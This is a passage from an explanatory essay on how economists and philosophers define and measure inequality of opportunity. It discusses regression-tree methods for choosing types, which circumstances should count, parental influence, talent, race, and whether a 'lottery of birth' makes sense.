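Researchers usually respond by merging categories. They might reduce a long list of occupations to manual and non-manual work, or all ethnic groups to majority and minority. This makes the averages more reliable but hides more differences in circumstances, and careful researchers can disagree about which categories to merge. The resulting estimate may be too low because of the hidden differences or too high because of the small groups, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on inequality of opportunity.

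### Letting the data draw the types

Brunori, Hufe and Mahler (2023), in *The roots of inequality*, propose using regression trees, a machine-learning method, to choose the partition. A tree starts with everyone in one type and divides them in two again and again:

1. Find the circumstance most strongly associated with income.
2. Divide its categories into two groups so that the difference in average income between them is as statistically significant as possible.
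3. Repeat both steps separately within each group.
4. Stop when no further division would produce a significant difference.

The groups that remain are the types. The significance tests are meant to stop us from dividing people by irrelevant traits, such as surname initial. Repeated divisions can show combined effects of circumstances that a simpler model would miss. For example, a poor childhood may affect men and women differently.

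Ferreira and Brunori grew such a tree for British people aged 35 to 50 in 2009. They required at least 200 people in each type and a very strict significance level. The tree first separated people whose mothers had at most a primary education from everyone else, and ended with nine types. The worst-off were immigrants from Turkey, Pakistan, Poland, Bangladesh or Canada whose mothers hadn't gone beyond primary school. Their average household income, adjusted for household size, was £1,225 a month, or 58% of the national average. The best-off were also immigrants, some from Poland and Canada, but their mothers had at least an upper secondary education. Their average income was 57% above the national average.

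Few researchers would have guessed these types in advance, and it is useful to know that the effect of being an immigrant depends so much on a mother's education. But it is hard to believe that Canadians and Bangladeshis with less educated mothers face the same prospects in Britain. The sample presumably contained too few such Canadians to show a difference. The tree separates only groups whose averages we can tell apart, so people in the same group may still have quite different chances.

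The tree also depends on how we value a prospect. When Ferreira and Brunori used a method that compares whole income distributions instead of averages, they got eight types. One consisted mainly of Black and Asian people whose parents had medium or high education. Their average income was 3% above the national average, but their incomes were unusually spread out. The poorest members of this type were among the worst-off compared with people at the same rank in other types, while those around the 80th percentile were the second best-off. A tree based on averages could easily miss this spread, which would matter to an evaluator who dislikes risk.

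A single tree is also unstable, because replacing a few respondents can change an early division and every division after it. Researchers therefore often grow a forest of many trees, each using a random part of the sample and a random selection of circumstances, and average the trees' predictions for each person. Forests usually predict better than single trees, but they don't give us one partition of the population into types. Each person's predicted income is an average over many groups, so she has no single type whose income distribution we could call her prospect.

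Brunori and colleagues tested trees and forests on data from 31 European countries. They found that some standard methods overestimated inequality of opportunity in the Nordic countries and underestimated it in Germany and France, which made these countries look more alike than they are. They acknowledge that their method can't correct for circumstances missing from the data, and that the remaining bias can be large in small samples.

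The number of types we find also depends on the size of the survey, because a larger sample reveals smaller differences. Ferreira and Brunori used samples of 4,700 people for every year they studied, so that a change in sample size wouldn't look like a change in British society. This doesn't tell us how many types Britain has. Trees are a good way to estimate differences between groups, but we first have to decide which circumstances count.

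### Should society choose the types?

Ferreira and Brunori suggest that a society could choose its own types, with citizens deciding by democratic deliberation which inherited characteristics shouldn't affect people's incomes. They expect most societies to include race, sex and some aspects of family background, and to disagree about genes. Choosing types this way would give governments a stable standard that they can explain to voters, and would prevent researchers from choosing whichever partition produces the result they want.

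However, if most people in a caste society consider caste differences natural, they may leave caste off the list, and their society will then look fairer than one that includes it. A rural child's real chance also doesn't become 40% because citizens vote to ignore where she grew up. Using a society's own list measures how far it lives up to its ideals, which is worth knowing but isn't the same as people's prospects.

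### Should every unchosen factor count?

Another answer is to include everything people didn't choose that affects their incomes. Caste would then count, whatever the majority thinks. This answer also explains why researchers treat missing circumstances as a defect in their data.

Some unchosen factors don't seem unfair. Brunori's example is age. Nobody chooses to be 25, and 25-year-olds usually earn less than 45-year-olds, but if everyone passes through both ages, this needn't make anyone's life worse than anyone else's. We could avoid this problem by measuring incomes over whole lives. Luck is harder to deal with. If a storm destroys one of two similar shops, the two owners would belong to different types, because neither chose which shop was hit. But nobody could have known this before the storm, so incomes that already reflect the damage don't really describe the owners' prospects.

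Determinism is a more serious threat. Suppose that everything a person does results from her genes, her upbringing and other causes she didn't choose. If all these causes are circumstances, people with the same circumstances always make the same choices and earn the same income. All inequality is then between types, and equality of opportunity requires equal incomes. Ramos and Van de gaer note that hard determinists, who deny that we have free will, treat nearly every observable factor as a circumstance. Ferreira and Brunori quote the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who argues that we can't separate a person from the effects of her past interactions with her circumstances because the product of those interactions "is the person".

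Roemer replies that people can be responsible for actions that have causes, a view called compatibilism. He generally holds people responsible for what they decide through calm, conscious thought, even if science could one day trace the decision to their circumstances. When a co-author suggested using brain scans as circumstances, Roemer strongly opposed it. He argues that every action has a corresponding brain state, so finding that state doesn't show that the person wasn't responsible.

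This is a good reason not to excuse people just because we can predict what they will do. But it fits awkwardly with Roemer's advice to measure as many circumstances as possible, because parental income also predicts people's choices, many of which are calm and conscious. Roemer would say that we need a causal theory before we excuse anyone, but neuroscientists might eventually have a better one than economists do. To keep some room for effort, we have to make a moral judgement about which causes excuse people. The answer "everything unchosen" therefore still requires the kind of judgement that the previous answer left to society.

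### Should we fix an age?

A third possibility is to pick an age and count everything known about a person by then as a circumstance. Suppose poor families all move after their children are born, and nothing at birth shows which will end up in cities and which in the countryside. At birth, every child with poor parents has a 40% chance of $2. By 16, some have a 70% chance and the others 10%. Welfare is 0.330 if we judge the society by children's prospects at birth and 0.292 if we judge it by their prospects at 16. These figures don't conflict, because they describe prospects at different ages.

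Fixing an age also makes it easier to deal with irrelevant groups. We can include surname initials among the facts known at birth, since they won't affect the result unless they really make a difference, for example because employers discriminate against certain names. (With a small sample, we would still need something like a tree to avoid being misled by chance.)

Ferreira and Brunori propose setting the age cutoff at birth, so that only what people inherit at birth counts. They call the resulting differences "inherited inequality". This lets them avoid defining effort or deciding what people are responsible for. But it leaves out a bad primary school or a serious accident at the age of five, for which nobody would blame the child. In practice this often makes little difference to the estimates, because most studies use only circumstances fixed by birth.

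Brunori suggests looking at the age of criminal responsibility, which averages about 13 in rich countries. In a study of access to university, he and his co-authors counted pupils' test scores at 14 as a circumstance. Roemer gives 16 as an example, and says a person's complete biography up to that age should count as a circumstance. Laziness before 16 would then be a circumstance too, and he accepts that this has "quite radical implications for redistributive policy among adults". He thinks governments should respond by helping children early enough that nearly all have good skills by 16, rather than by choosing a lower age.

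No two complete biographies are the same, so if we used them to define types, each person would be a separate type. At 16, her future income may still depend on many choices and a good deal of luck, but we will only ever observe one income for her. If we treat that income as her prospect, we will mistake all her later effort and luck for circumstances. To estimate her chances, we have to group her with people whose biographies are similar, and decide which similarities matter.

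Determinism is a problem for this answer too. If her income could be predicted from a complete description of the world at her birth, then given all the facts, her chance of $2 was always either 0 or 1. To give her a chance in between, we have to count only the facts that someone could realistically know at the chosen age. That restriction is reasonable and suits a government deciding which children to help, but it makes her prospect an estimate that depends on how much the government can find out about her.

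## Is a person's type really fixed and unchosen?

Even after we choose a list of circumstances and an age at which to apply it, we still have to decide what it means to belong to a type. It is natural to picture a type as something a person receives at the start of life, which then shapes what happens to her. This picture combines four claims:

- She didn't choose her type.
- Her type can't change.
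- Her type comes before the treatment and opportunities we want to judge.
- Her type causes her prospects to differ from other people's.

Each claim can be true without the others. Nobody chooses their age, but it changes every year. People choose their tattoos but can't easily remove them. Parental income fits all of the claims fairly well, which may be why the rich/poor example seems straightforward. Religion, talent and race fit them less well.

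### Groups that people can leave

Children inherit a home region and often a religion, which they can keep or leave as adults. Of the 80 people with poor parents in the earlier example, half grew up in cities and half in the countryside. Suppose the four people from the countryside who earn $2 all moved to a city first, and nobody else moved.

| How we sort people | City: share earning $2 | Countryside: share earning $2 |
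|---|---|---|
| By childhood home | 28 of 40 (70%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| By present home | 32 of 44 (73%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |

Sorting people by where they live now makes the countryside look hopeless, because everyone who succeeded has left. Sorting them by childhood home avoids this problem, but the 36 people who stayed had a 10% chance of success only if they could have moved too. If moving required a relative with a spare room in the city, the four people who had one belonged to a different type from the other 36.

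Leaving a religion can be possible but require great sacrifice. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a dispute about an orthodox Jew who can have a job only if he takes off his yarmulke. Bhikhu Parekh thinks the job isn't an opportunity for him, because taking it would violate a deep commitment. On that view, his lower income would be partly due to a circumstance. Brian Barry thinks people's opportunities are objective and don't depend on their values, so on his view the man had the opportunity and turned it down.

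Some penalties for chosen group membership are clearly unfair. Suppose a woman from the majority religion converts to a minority one at 30, and employers then offer her less for the same work. She chose her religion and could leave it, but she has the same complaint as someone born into it. We might hold her responsible for the income she loses by refusing to work on holy days, but not for other people's prejudice. But if we sort people by childhood religion, she counts as a member of the majority, and her lower pay looks like a result of her effort. The ex-ante view can therefore miss discrimination against people who change groups as adults.

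### Becoming responsible gradually

Schooling is harder to classify because people start making decisions about it while they are still growing up. Roemer uses a single age of consent for simplicity, but suggests that we might hold children increasingly responsible as they get older, and fully responsible only at about 18. This is more realistic, since children mature gradually, but it is hard to combine with types because a person either belongs to a type or doesn't.

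Suppose the 80 people with poor parents differ in schooling instead of childhood home, and the 40 with the 10% chance are those who left school at 15. As before, welfare at θ = 2 is 0.292 if we treat the two groups as separate types and 0.330 if we treat them as one. We would treat them as one type only if we held 15-year-olds responsible for leaving school.

An evaluator who thinks 15-year-olds are half responsible could average the two figures and get 0.311. But she would no longer be using a single partition, so she couldn't say what prospect a boy who left school at 15 had faced. She would also have to explain why he was half responsible and not a third.

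### What parents pass on

Young children choose very little, and their parents choose a great deal for them. Dardanoni, Fields and colleagues (2006), in *How Demanding Should Equality of Opportunity Be*, a chapter Roemer co-wrote, list four ways in which parents affect their children's chances:

1. They provide social connections.
2. They form their children's beliefs and skills through family culture and investment.
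3. They pass on native ability genetically.
4. They instil preferences and aspirations.

They think most people would accept these as circumstances in roughly this order. Nearly everyone objects when people get ahead because their parents are well connected, but few would excuse adults from responsibility for ambitions their parents instilled in them. Each item added to the list of circumstances makes equality of opportunity more demanding.

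If we define types by parental income, we count all four influences at once. Dardanoni and colleagues argue that the common test of whether children's incomes are independent of their parents' therefore assumes the most demanding version of equality of opportunity, which few people accept.

In *Would Equal Opportunity Mean More Mobility?*, Jencks and Tach (2005) also argue that equal opportunity doesn't require society to stop parents from passing on their values. Parents who care more about saving souls or making art than about money will tend to have children with the same priorities. If we judge types by income, missionaries' children will probably be a disadvantaged type, but it would be strange to compensate them by taxing accountants' children.

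Jencks and Tach tentatively conclude that inherited genes and values together explain about half of the correlation between parents' and children's earnings. They don't think equal opportunity requires us to remove either influence. If they are right, comparing types by parental income could greatly exaggerate inequality of opportunity, even though economists usually call the resulting estimates lower bounds.

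To separate these influences, Dardanoni and colleagues used IQ as a measure of native ability and a person's own education as a measure of preferences. They then compared people who matched on both measures but whose parents had different amounts of schooling. They found very weak support for equality of opportunity among people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957, and none in Britain. But education is a poor measure of preferences, because some people leave school when their families need money. Comparing only people with the same education therefore hides part of their parents' influence.

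Even when an influence is clearly a circumstance, it may be wrong to remove it. Roemer discusses taxing upper-middle-class parents for reading to their children, a policy he thinks no society today would support. He would rather provide more teaching staff, so that every child has an adult who reads to them. That would help but not close the gap, because children whose parents read to them would benefit from both. Lane Kenworthy, in *Equality of opportunity*, argues that few of us truly want equal opportunity, since it would require "massive intervention in home life".

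Governments can try to compensate children outside the home instead. In a study described by Roemer and Trannoy, Betts and Roemer calculated how the United States would have had to divide its secondary-school budget to equalise young men's later wages. With an average budget of $2,500 per student, schools would have had to spend $5,360 on each student whose parents had the least education and $1,100 on each whose parents had the most. *The Impact of the Level and Timing of Parental Resources* (Eshaghnia, Heckman and Landersø, 2024) provides some evidence that parents' financial resources partly offset a lack of other support for their children's development, but it doesn't show that public spending would work equally well.

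Roemer and Trannoy treat parental freedom, like privacy, as a limit on the policies a government may use. This seems right, because a child whose parents never read to her has a disadvantage she didn't choose. Parents' freedom may be a good reason not to remove all of that disadvantage, but it doesn't make it fair. James Heckman would set the limit differently for some children, since he thinks paternalistic intervention may be appropriate in certain dysfunctional families before children start school.

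### Is talent a circumstance?

If inherited wealth is unfair because the child did nothing to earn it, inherited talent seems unfair for the same reason. Two brothers may grow up in the same home and go to the same school, but one finds mathematics easy and the other doesn't. Roemer and Trannoy explain that Rawls, Dworkin and Cohen, despite their many disagreements, all thought people's natural talents were a matter of luck.

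How much a genetic disadvantage harms someone depends partly on what society does about it. Jencks and Tach point out that giving every child glasses helps only the short-sighted ones, which reduces inequality in how well children see. They also call it a mistake to say that society can fix bad environments but not bad genes, because damage from a bad environment is often just as permanent.

Another objection is that people deserve rewards for doing things well, even when this takes talent. The fastest runner deserves the medal although she did nothing to deserve her long legs. In a 1991 survey that Jencks and Tach discuss, most adults in rich democracies agreed that more intelligent or more skilful workers deserve to earn more. But the question combined intelligence with skill, so some respondents may have been thinking of workers who had trained hard. Even if the runner deserves the medal,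 it doesn't follow that she deserves a million dollars, or that a slower runner had the same chance of winning.

Libertarians such as Robert Nozick object that people own themselves. On this view, a singer is entitled to whatever her audience freely pays her, whether or not she deserves her voice. But this is an objection to redistribution, and her voice could still be a circumstance. The objection also covers inherited wealth, because if she may keep what she earns, she can presumably give it to her children. Someone who finds it convincing should probably reject the ex-ante view as a guide to taxation, rather than just remove talent from the list of circumstances.

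We can count talent as a circumstance without giving everyone an equal chance of becoming a surgeon. Roemer thinks surgeons' qualifying exams should depend entirely on merit, because patients will immediately depend on the people who pass. He also jokes about equal opportunities for short basketball players, and explains that the enjoyment of millions of fans matters more than fairness to a few players. We can select the best surgeons and still tax their incomes to help people with less talent.

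Native ability is hard to separate from upbringing in practice. The students in the Wisconsin data took their IQ tests in eleventh grade, after years with their parents and teachers. An evaluator who accepts differences in these scores as fair would therefore also accept some effects of parents' choices.

### Does race come before unequal treatment?

People don't choose their race and usually can't change it, but it is less clear that their race comes before the treatment they receive. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a society imagined by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. Some people in it, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. Being a Royal largely means being treated this way. If everyone else stopped treating the people in capes as superior,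 they would arguably no longer be Royals.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) takes a similar view of race. She accepts the constructivist theory that slavery, colonisation, segregation and other practices created the racial categories of the United States. If she is right, race isn't a neutral starting point to which people then add unequal treatment.

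A common definition of discrimination asks how others would have treated someone "had their race and only their race been different", as *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) puts it. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this question makes no sense, because race has shaped so much of the person's life, including schooling, health care and neighbourhood. She compares it to asking what difference it makes to be Germany rather than Uruguay, once we remove each country's history, institutions and language.

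Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effects of perceived race instead of race itself. We can then ask what an employer would have done if he had thought an applicant was white. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant approach in causal inference research. But as Weinberger points out, the current employer's perception can't explain why an applicant has fewer qualifications. The ex-ante view also concerns those earlier disadvantages.

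Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, instead divide race into elements. These include skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status (Wasow 2015, *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*). Researchers can't change a person's whole race, but they can change one element, such as the name on a job application, and measure the effect.

Kohler-Hausmann replies that the elements of race may get their effects from how they fit together, so changing one could alter what the others do. *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (Pepinsky 2014), an early response to Sen and Wasow, suggests that such experiments change the conditions in which people encounter race, rather than race or its elements.

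Weinberger defends the experiments differently. In a well-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with names associated with either black or white Americans, and found that the names affected how many employers called back. Weinberger argues that the name matters as a signal of race, not as a part of it. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decides that originals are worth more than forgeries, but an original is still an original when it is mislabeled, and we can change the label to find out how authenticity affects the price.

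This is a good defence of the résumé study, but Weinberger admits that the method works less well when there are many signals. Academics staged the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with actors of the opposite sex, who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many people in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original. This may not mean that sexism hadn't hurt her, because people may judge the same smile differently in a man and a woman. A fairer test would change the smile as well, and then perhaps the tone of voice, and it isn't clear where to stop.

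The same difficulty arises if we ask how race affects someone's prospects over a whole life. An experiment can show that employers discriminate when they read résumés, but it can't tell us what a black woman's lifetime prospects would have been if she were white. (Whether she would still be the same person is a separate question.)

We can compare prospects without answering that question. Suppose a society has 100 black people and 100 white people. The chance of earning $2 is 30% for anyone who grows up in a poor neighbourhood and 80% for anyone who grows up in a rich one, whatever their race. But 80 of the black people and only 20 of the white people grow up in poor neighbourhoods, so 40% of black people and 70% of white people earn $2.

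A researcher who compares people from the same neighbourhood will find no effect of race, but someone who counts segregation as part of race will say that race makes a difference of 30 percentage points. An essay by Phenomenal World (2020) criticises research that measures only the racial inequality that remains after accounting for broader differences in housing, education and health. The ex-ante evaluator doesn't have to take sides, because if she sorts people by both race and neighbourhood, she will find prospects of 30% and 80% whichever circumstance we blame for the difference.

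Choosing a remedy for unequal opportunity takes more information than judging whether it exists. Betts and Roemer compared ways of dividing a hypothetical school budget. If schools spent the same on everyone, 15% of black workers would reach the top two fifths of wages. Dividing the budget by parental education alone would raise that share to only 18%, while dividing it by race would raise it to almost 36%. Roemer and Trannoy conclude that helping people on the basis of their families' socioeconomic status addresses only a small part of the disadvantage of black workers.

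If unequal treatment is part of what race is, a society that ended it might no longer have races in the present sense, so we shouldn't picture equality as the same races with better prospects. Wienand and colleagues' formula can still evaluate such a society, because it uses only the size and prospects of each type, and everyone could belong to one type.

### Predicting incomes without explaining them

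A child's race, neighbourhood and parents' incomes may all predict her later income even if we don't know which of them causes it. Ferreira and Brunori think prediction is enough to measure unfairness. They describe the usual theory of inequality of opportunity as combining the compensation and reward principles with the assumption that everything affecting income is either a circumstance or effort.

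Their own concept, inherited inequality, requires only a weaker version of the compensation principle. In a fair society, they say, people's incomes would be statistically independent of the characteristics they inherit at birth. The income distribution would then be the same in every inherited type, and knowing someone's sex, race and parents wouldn't help us predict their income.

We measure inherited inequality by predicting each person's income from those characteristics and calculating how unequal the predictions are. If parental income is the only characteristic, this gives a common measure of social mobility. For example, if the correlation between parents' and children's log incomes is 0.5, parental income predicts a quarter of the variance in children's log incomes.

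This approach doesn't need a reward principle, so it should also suit the critics Ferreira and Brunori mention, who doubt that the enormous pay of the most successful chief executives is fair.

However, a characteristic can predict income without anything being unfair. Suppose everyone earns $20,000 at 25 and $40,000 at 45. Half of an ethnic majority are 25 and half are 45, but three quarters of a minority are 25 and the rest are 45. The majority's average income is then $30,000 and the minority's is $25,000. Ethnicity predicts income, although people in both groups earn the same at each age. Comparing people of the same age removes the false impression of unfairness, but we know to do this only because we understand why the incomes differ.

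Prediction can also suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose rich families all use the same maternity hospital. Being born there will predict a high income, and if a survey doesn't record parental income, the hospital may be a useful substitute for it. But sending poor mothers to that hospital won't make their children rich. Roemer is right that we need a causal theory to decide what to change, though we can measure a gap between groups without one.

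### Is it enough that people aren't responsible for their type?

A defender of the ex-ante view could mostly give up the idea that a type is a fixed starting point. She could say that the view depends only on the claim that people shouldn't be held responsible for belonging to their type.

In *Equal Opportunity, Equality, and Responsibility*, Voorhoeve takes a distinction from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that strengthens this defence. It separates moral responsibility, which concerns when we may praise or blame someone, from substantive responsibility, which concerns how people's options and choices affect what they can claim from each other. The woman who converts at 30 is morally responsible for her decision, but she needn't bear the consequences of employers' prejudice. The same is true if people can leave her group, or if unequal treatment helped to create it.

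This is a good reply to the objection that types aren't fixed, but it doesn't show how much of a gap is unfair. Suppose women earn less than men partly because employers underpay them and partly because more women prefer shorter hours. A woman isn't responsible for being a woman, but she may still be responsible for her working hours. To decide whether to remove the whole gap, we need to know what causes it and whether people are responsible for the choices involved, given their backgrounds.

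The defence also leaves open whether a type's income distribution is the prospect each member faces. Voorhoeve argues that we should value people's options by what they can achieve through their choices, even if they don't achieve it. We can accept that none of the 80 people with poor parents is responsible for having them and still not know which of the 48 who earn $1 could have earned $2.

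## Was there ever a person without a type?

Phrases like "the lottery of birth" and "before she learns her type" suggest that a person exists first and then receives parents, a sex and a set of genes. Rawls encouraged this picture by describing each person's starting point as the outcome of two lotteries, a social one for the circumstances of her birth and a natural one for her biological potential (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Justice and Bad Luck*). Nobody deserves the result of a lottery, so nobody can justify a better start in life as deserved.

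Some philosophers object that nobody took part in these lotteries. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person can be lucky or unlucky in a lottery only if she could have had a different result.
2. Some of the features that the lottery of birth supposedly hands out are essential to the people who have them, meaning that those people couldn't have existed without them.
3. So nobody was lucky or unlucky to receive those features.

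If the ex-ante view relies on a lottery of birth, it may therefore rely on something that couldn't have happened.

### Could you have had different parents?

The second step owes most to the philosopher Saul Kripke. Speaks (2005), in *Kripke on the necessary a posteriori II*, describes Kripke's example of a wooden table. We can imagine a table that looks exactly like this one but is made of ice from the Thames. Kripke thought we would then be imagining a different table, because this one couldn't have been made from any other material.

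He took the same view of people. Queen Elizabeth II could have been swapped with another baby and never become queen, but he thought she couldn't have been born to different parents. *On the Non-Necessity of Origin* (2020) makes clear that "parents" here means the people whose bodies produced the sperm and egg, so a person could have had different adoptive parents.

Many people find this plausible, but it is hard to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties*, the intuition behind it is weaker than the intuitions behind logic and mathematics, and the arguments for it are more controversial. Penelope Mackie defends roughly the opposite view, that there are almost no limits to how different a thing might have been.

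Derek Parfit made a more modest claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If your parents had conceived a few months earlier or later, he argued, you would never have existed, because a different sperm and egg would have met. He doubted that many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

Parfit's claim is about what *would* have happened, and Kripke's is about what *could* have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* illustrates the difference with a house that burned down because Ed lit a cigarette. Without the cigarette the house wouldn't have burned down, but it could have, perhaps because of a faulty wire.

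### Luck in being who one is

Thomas Nagel gave the name "constitutive luck" to luck in the kind of person one is, including one's abilities and temperament. He was mainly interested in praise and blame. Nobody controls whether they are naturally timid or quick-tempered, yet we judge people for how they behave as a result. He worried that if we set aside everything that depends on what a person can't control, there might be nothing left to judge.

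Rescher (1994), in *Luck and the Enigmas of Fate*, denies that anyone can be lucky to be who they are. Luck requires chance, and a player in a game of chance exists before the draw, but no "identity-bereft individual" existed before being given a talent for mathematics. Rescher would call a woman with this talent fortunate, not lucky, to have it. She could still be lucky in other ways, such as happening to meet someone who helped her develop it. *Luck and Identity* reaches a similar conclusion by considering regret. If you wish that the circumstances that make you who you are had been different, you are wishing to be someone else, which isn't a coherent regret about your own life.

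Rescher also counts a person's social and economic background as fortune rather than luck. This view is harder to accept, because a person can exist before chance determines her upbringing. *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* discusses identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933, whose parents soon separated. Oskar Stöhr's mother took him to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth. Jack Yufe stayed in Trinidad with their father, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli Navy. If the parents had tossed a coin to decide who took which boy, each twin would have had an even chance of either childhood.

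Even where Rescher is right about the word "luck", it isn't clear how much that matters for justice. If we call a woman unfortunate instead of unlucky, she still has the same income and the same reasons to complain about it.

### Which circumstances could a person have lacked?

Biological parents are the most plausible example of an essential circumstance. Parental income isn't essential. If a poor couple win a fortune when their daughter is a month old, she will grow up with rich parents, but she will be the same girl.

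An adult who grew up poor can't undo her childhood poverty, but it isn't essential to her, because she could have had a richer childhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes properties that a person couldn't *lose* from properties that she couldn't have *lacked*. For example, someone who spent Christmas 2007 in Tennessee can never change that fact, but she could have spent it somewhere else.

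Parfit's claim does make it harder to describe that richer childhood. If her parents had become rich several years before she was born, they would probably have had a different child. To ask what *her* chances would have been with rich parents, we should imagine them becoming rich after she was conceived.

Sex and race are harder cases. A sperm's chromosomes normally determine a person's sex, but a person with a Y chromosome usually develops a female body if a gene on it called SRY doesn't work. With a mutation in that gene, the same sperm and egg could have produced a girl instead of a boy. Kripke's view that you had to come from a particular sperm and egg doesn't settle whether that girl would have been the same person as the boy.

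Whether a person could have existed without their race depends on what race is. If race is a matter of ancestry, it comes with a person's biological parents and is as essential to the person as having those parents. If it depends largely on how a society classifies and treats people, the same child could have lacked that race in a different society.

Even an essential feature needn't limit how well someone's life could have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutive Luck* points out that a person's genes could have changed before or after conception, and that a trait may be a talent in one society and useless in another. So it is doubtful that anyone can truthfully say of a richer person, "I could never have been that well off." In *Luck and the domain of distributive justice*, Schwartz (2010) also thinks it far from obvious that essential properties affect people's prospects.

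This is a good reply to anyone who thinks essential features make complaints about inequality meaningless. But it shows only that a person could have done better, not that she had any particular *chance* of doing so. In the rich/poor example, 20% of people have rich parents. A girl with poor parents could have grown up rich, but she never had a 20% chance of it.

### A caste society with a real lottery

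Would it matter morally if everyone really had faced a lottery? Brian Barry imagined a caste society that assigns each baby to a caste by fair lottery. Suppose the upper and lower castes have the same sizes and prospects as the rich and poor types. Before the draw, every baby has a real 50% chance of $2. The babies already exist, so there is no puzzle about identity.

This society still seems unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lottery may not make it any less unjust than an ordinary caste society. That is a problem for Vallentyne's view that equal prospects early in life are enough, and he concedes that such cases are difficult.

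An ex-ante evaluator who treats castes as types will condemn the society because the castes have unequal prospects. But if she counts only what people inherit at birth, she will put everyone in a single type and find no inequality of opportunity. Barry's example is a reason to assess prospects after the draw as well as before it. It also suggests that defenders of the ex-ante view lose little by admitting there is no lottery of birth, since a real one would do little to make unequal prospects fair.

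### Does the ex-ante view need a lottery of birth?

The objection refutes Harsanyi's claim, read literally, that a lottery before life gave every child an equal chance of being each individual. If Ann and Bob could not have been born to other parents, Bob never had a chance of being Ann. Harsanyi therefore can't use that chance to show that Bob has already been treated fairly.

But the ex-ante view compares people who already have types. An observer behind a veil of ignorance might treat the population shares in Wienand and colleagues' formula as her chances of belonging to each type, but the formula works just as well if the shares only measure the size of each type. The objection therefore applies to one justification for the calculation, not the calculation itself.

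A supporter of the veil of ignorance could reply that the lottery is just a way of being impartial. Grant and colleagues call accidents of birth "imaginary risks in the mind of the impartial observer". A judge who asks how a law would look to her if she were poor is trying not to favour people like herself, and she can do that without believing that she might have been born to other parents.

This reply seems right, but it means we can't tell someone with poor parents that she had a fair chance of having rich ones. It also leaves us with no reason to describe impartiality as a gamble. The judge could be just as impartial if she considered each person's complaint in turn, and she might then reach a different conclusion than if she maximised her expected utility behind the veil.

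### When only the evaluator is ignorant

Another reply is that someone can be uncertain about a fact that couldn't have been otherwise. A student who hasn't worked out whether 7,919 is prime can sensibly say it might or might not be, although only one answer is possible. Similarly, a woman with amnesia might not know who her parents are. If she knows that 20% of people in her society have rich parents, she can reasonably think there is a 20% chance hers are rich, even if she couldn't have had different parents.

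An observer behind the veil of ignorance, like the woman with amnesia, can put her overall chance of $2 at 50% without supposing that she once existed without parents. So the calculation from the pre-type standpoint makes sense even if Kripke is right.

But the 20% probability of having rich parents now describes only what she knows. It becomes 0 or 1 when a nurse tells her who she is, although nothing about her life has changed. If her parents turn out to be poor, it would be strange to tell her that the 20% had been an opportunity. The reply explains how an evaluator can reason about a society, but it doesn't show that the people in it had the chances the evaluator imagines.

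### A complaint that needs no earlier self

The best reply compares two people who exist, so it doesn't need the pre-type standpoint. A woman with poor parents can complain that her chance of $2 is 40% while a man with rich parents has a 90% chance, and that this isn't her fault. She doesn't have to claim that she could have been him, or that she once had no parents.

Susan Hurley agrees with Rescher that no lottery could assign essential properties, but suggested that we could still call them a matter of luck in a "thin" sense, in which something is a matter of luck for a person if the person isn't responsible for it. Schwartz objects that we are "not not-responsible" for our essential properties. Perhaps the idea is that responsibility makes sense only for things that could have been otherwise.

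Even if Schwartz is right and the woman isn't unlucky to have her parents, she can object that schools and employers give people with such parents worse chances. Similarly, Rescher thinks nobody can be lucky to have red hair, but a red-haired person can be lucky that a benefactor happened to choose red-haired people for a gift.

Levy (2019), in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, allows for bad luck without any lottery. A person can be unlucky to have a severe disability from birth, even if she couldn't have existed without it, because it matters to her, she doesn't control it and it is uncommon among her contemporaries. But the last condition doesn't suit inequality of opportunity. In the rich/poor example, 80% of people have poor parents, yet their complaint is no weaker than it would be if they were only 8% of the population. The complaint is better based on the comparison and the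 lack of fault than on rarity.

Sadurski (2007), in *Arbitrariness of Social and Natural Differences*, rejects the view that justice should correct for social background but respect natural differences because they are part of who people are. Suppose two people have equally severe disabilities, one from an infection in infancy and the other from a condition without which she would have been a different person. It would be strange to give the second person less help because her disability is a deeper part of her.

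### Does the absence of fault support equality?

Hurley had a separate objection, which also applies to the comparative complaint. In a debate with Arneson, she argued that we can't use the aim of removing the effects of luck to work out what equality requires or to justify equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her argument with two people stranded on different islands, one fertile and one barren. Neither is responsible for the difference between their harvests. But if we make the harvests equal, neither is responsible for that result either, so on the thin conception it is still a matter of luck.

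Hurley thought egalitarians face a dilemma. If bad luck means having less than others through no fault of one's own, removing it means removing inequality by definition, so bad luck gives us no independent reason to remove inequality. If it means having less than one would have had without the luck, we need to know what each person would have had, and those amounts might be unequal. In a review of Hurley's 2003 book *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge*, Rigstad adds that leaving things to luck can be perfectly fair, as when people in similar positions toss a coin.

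This is a strong argument against deriving equality from luck alone, but the woman with poor parents can appeal to another reason for equality. Voorhoeve bases people's claim to an equally valuable share of resources on their equal moral worth. The fact that the woman isn't at fault then only rules out one possible excuse for giving her less.

However, Voorhoeve limits this claim to cases where giving one person more leaves someone else with less. On his view, people with poor parents would generally have no complaint if a reform raised the rich type's chance of $2 from 90% to 95% without harming anyone, even though the gap would grow. This reform also counts as an improvement under Wienand and colleagues' formula.

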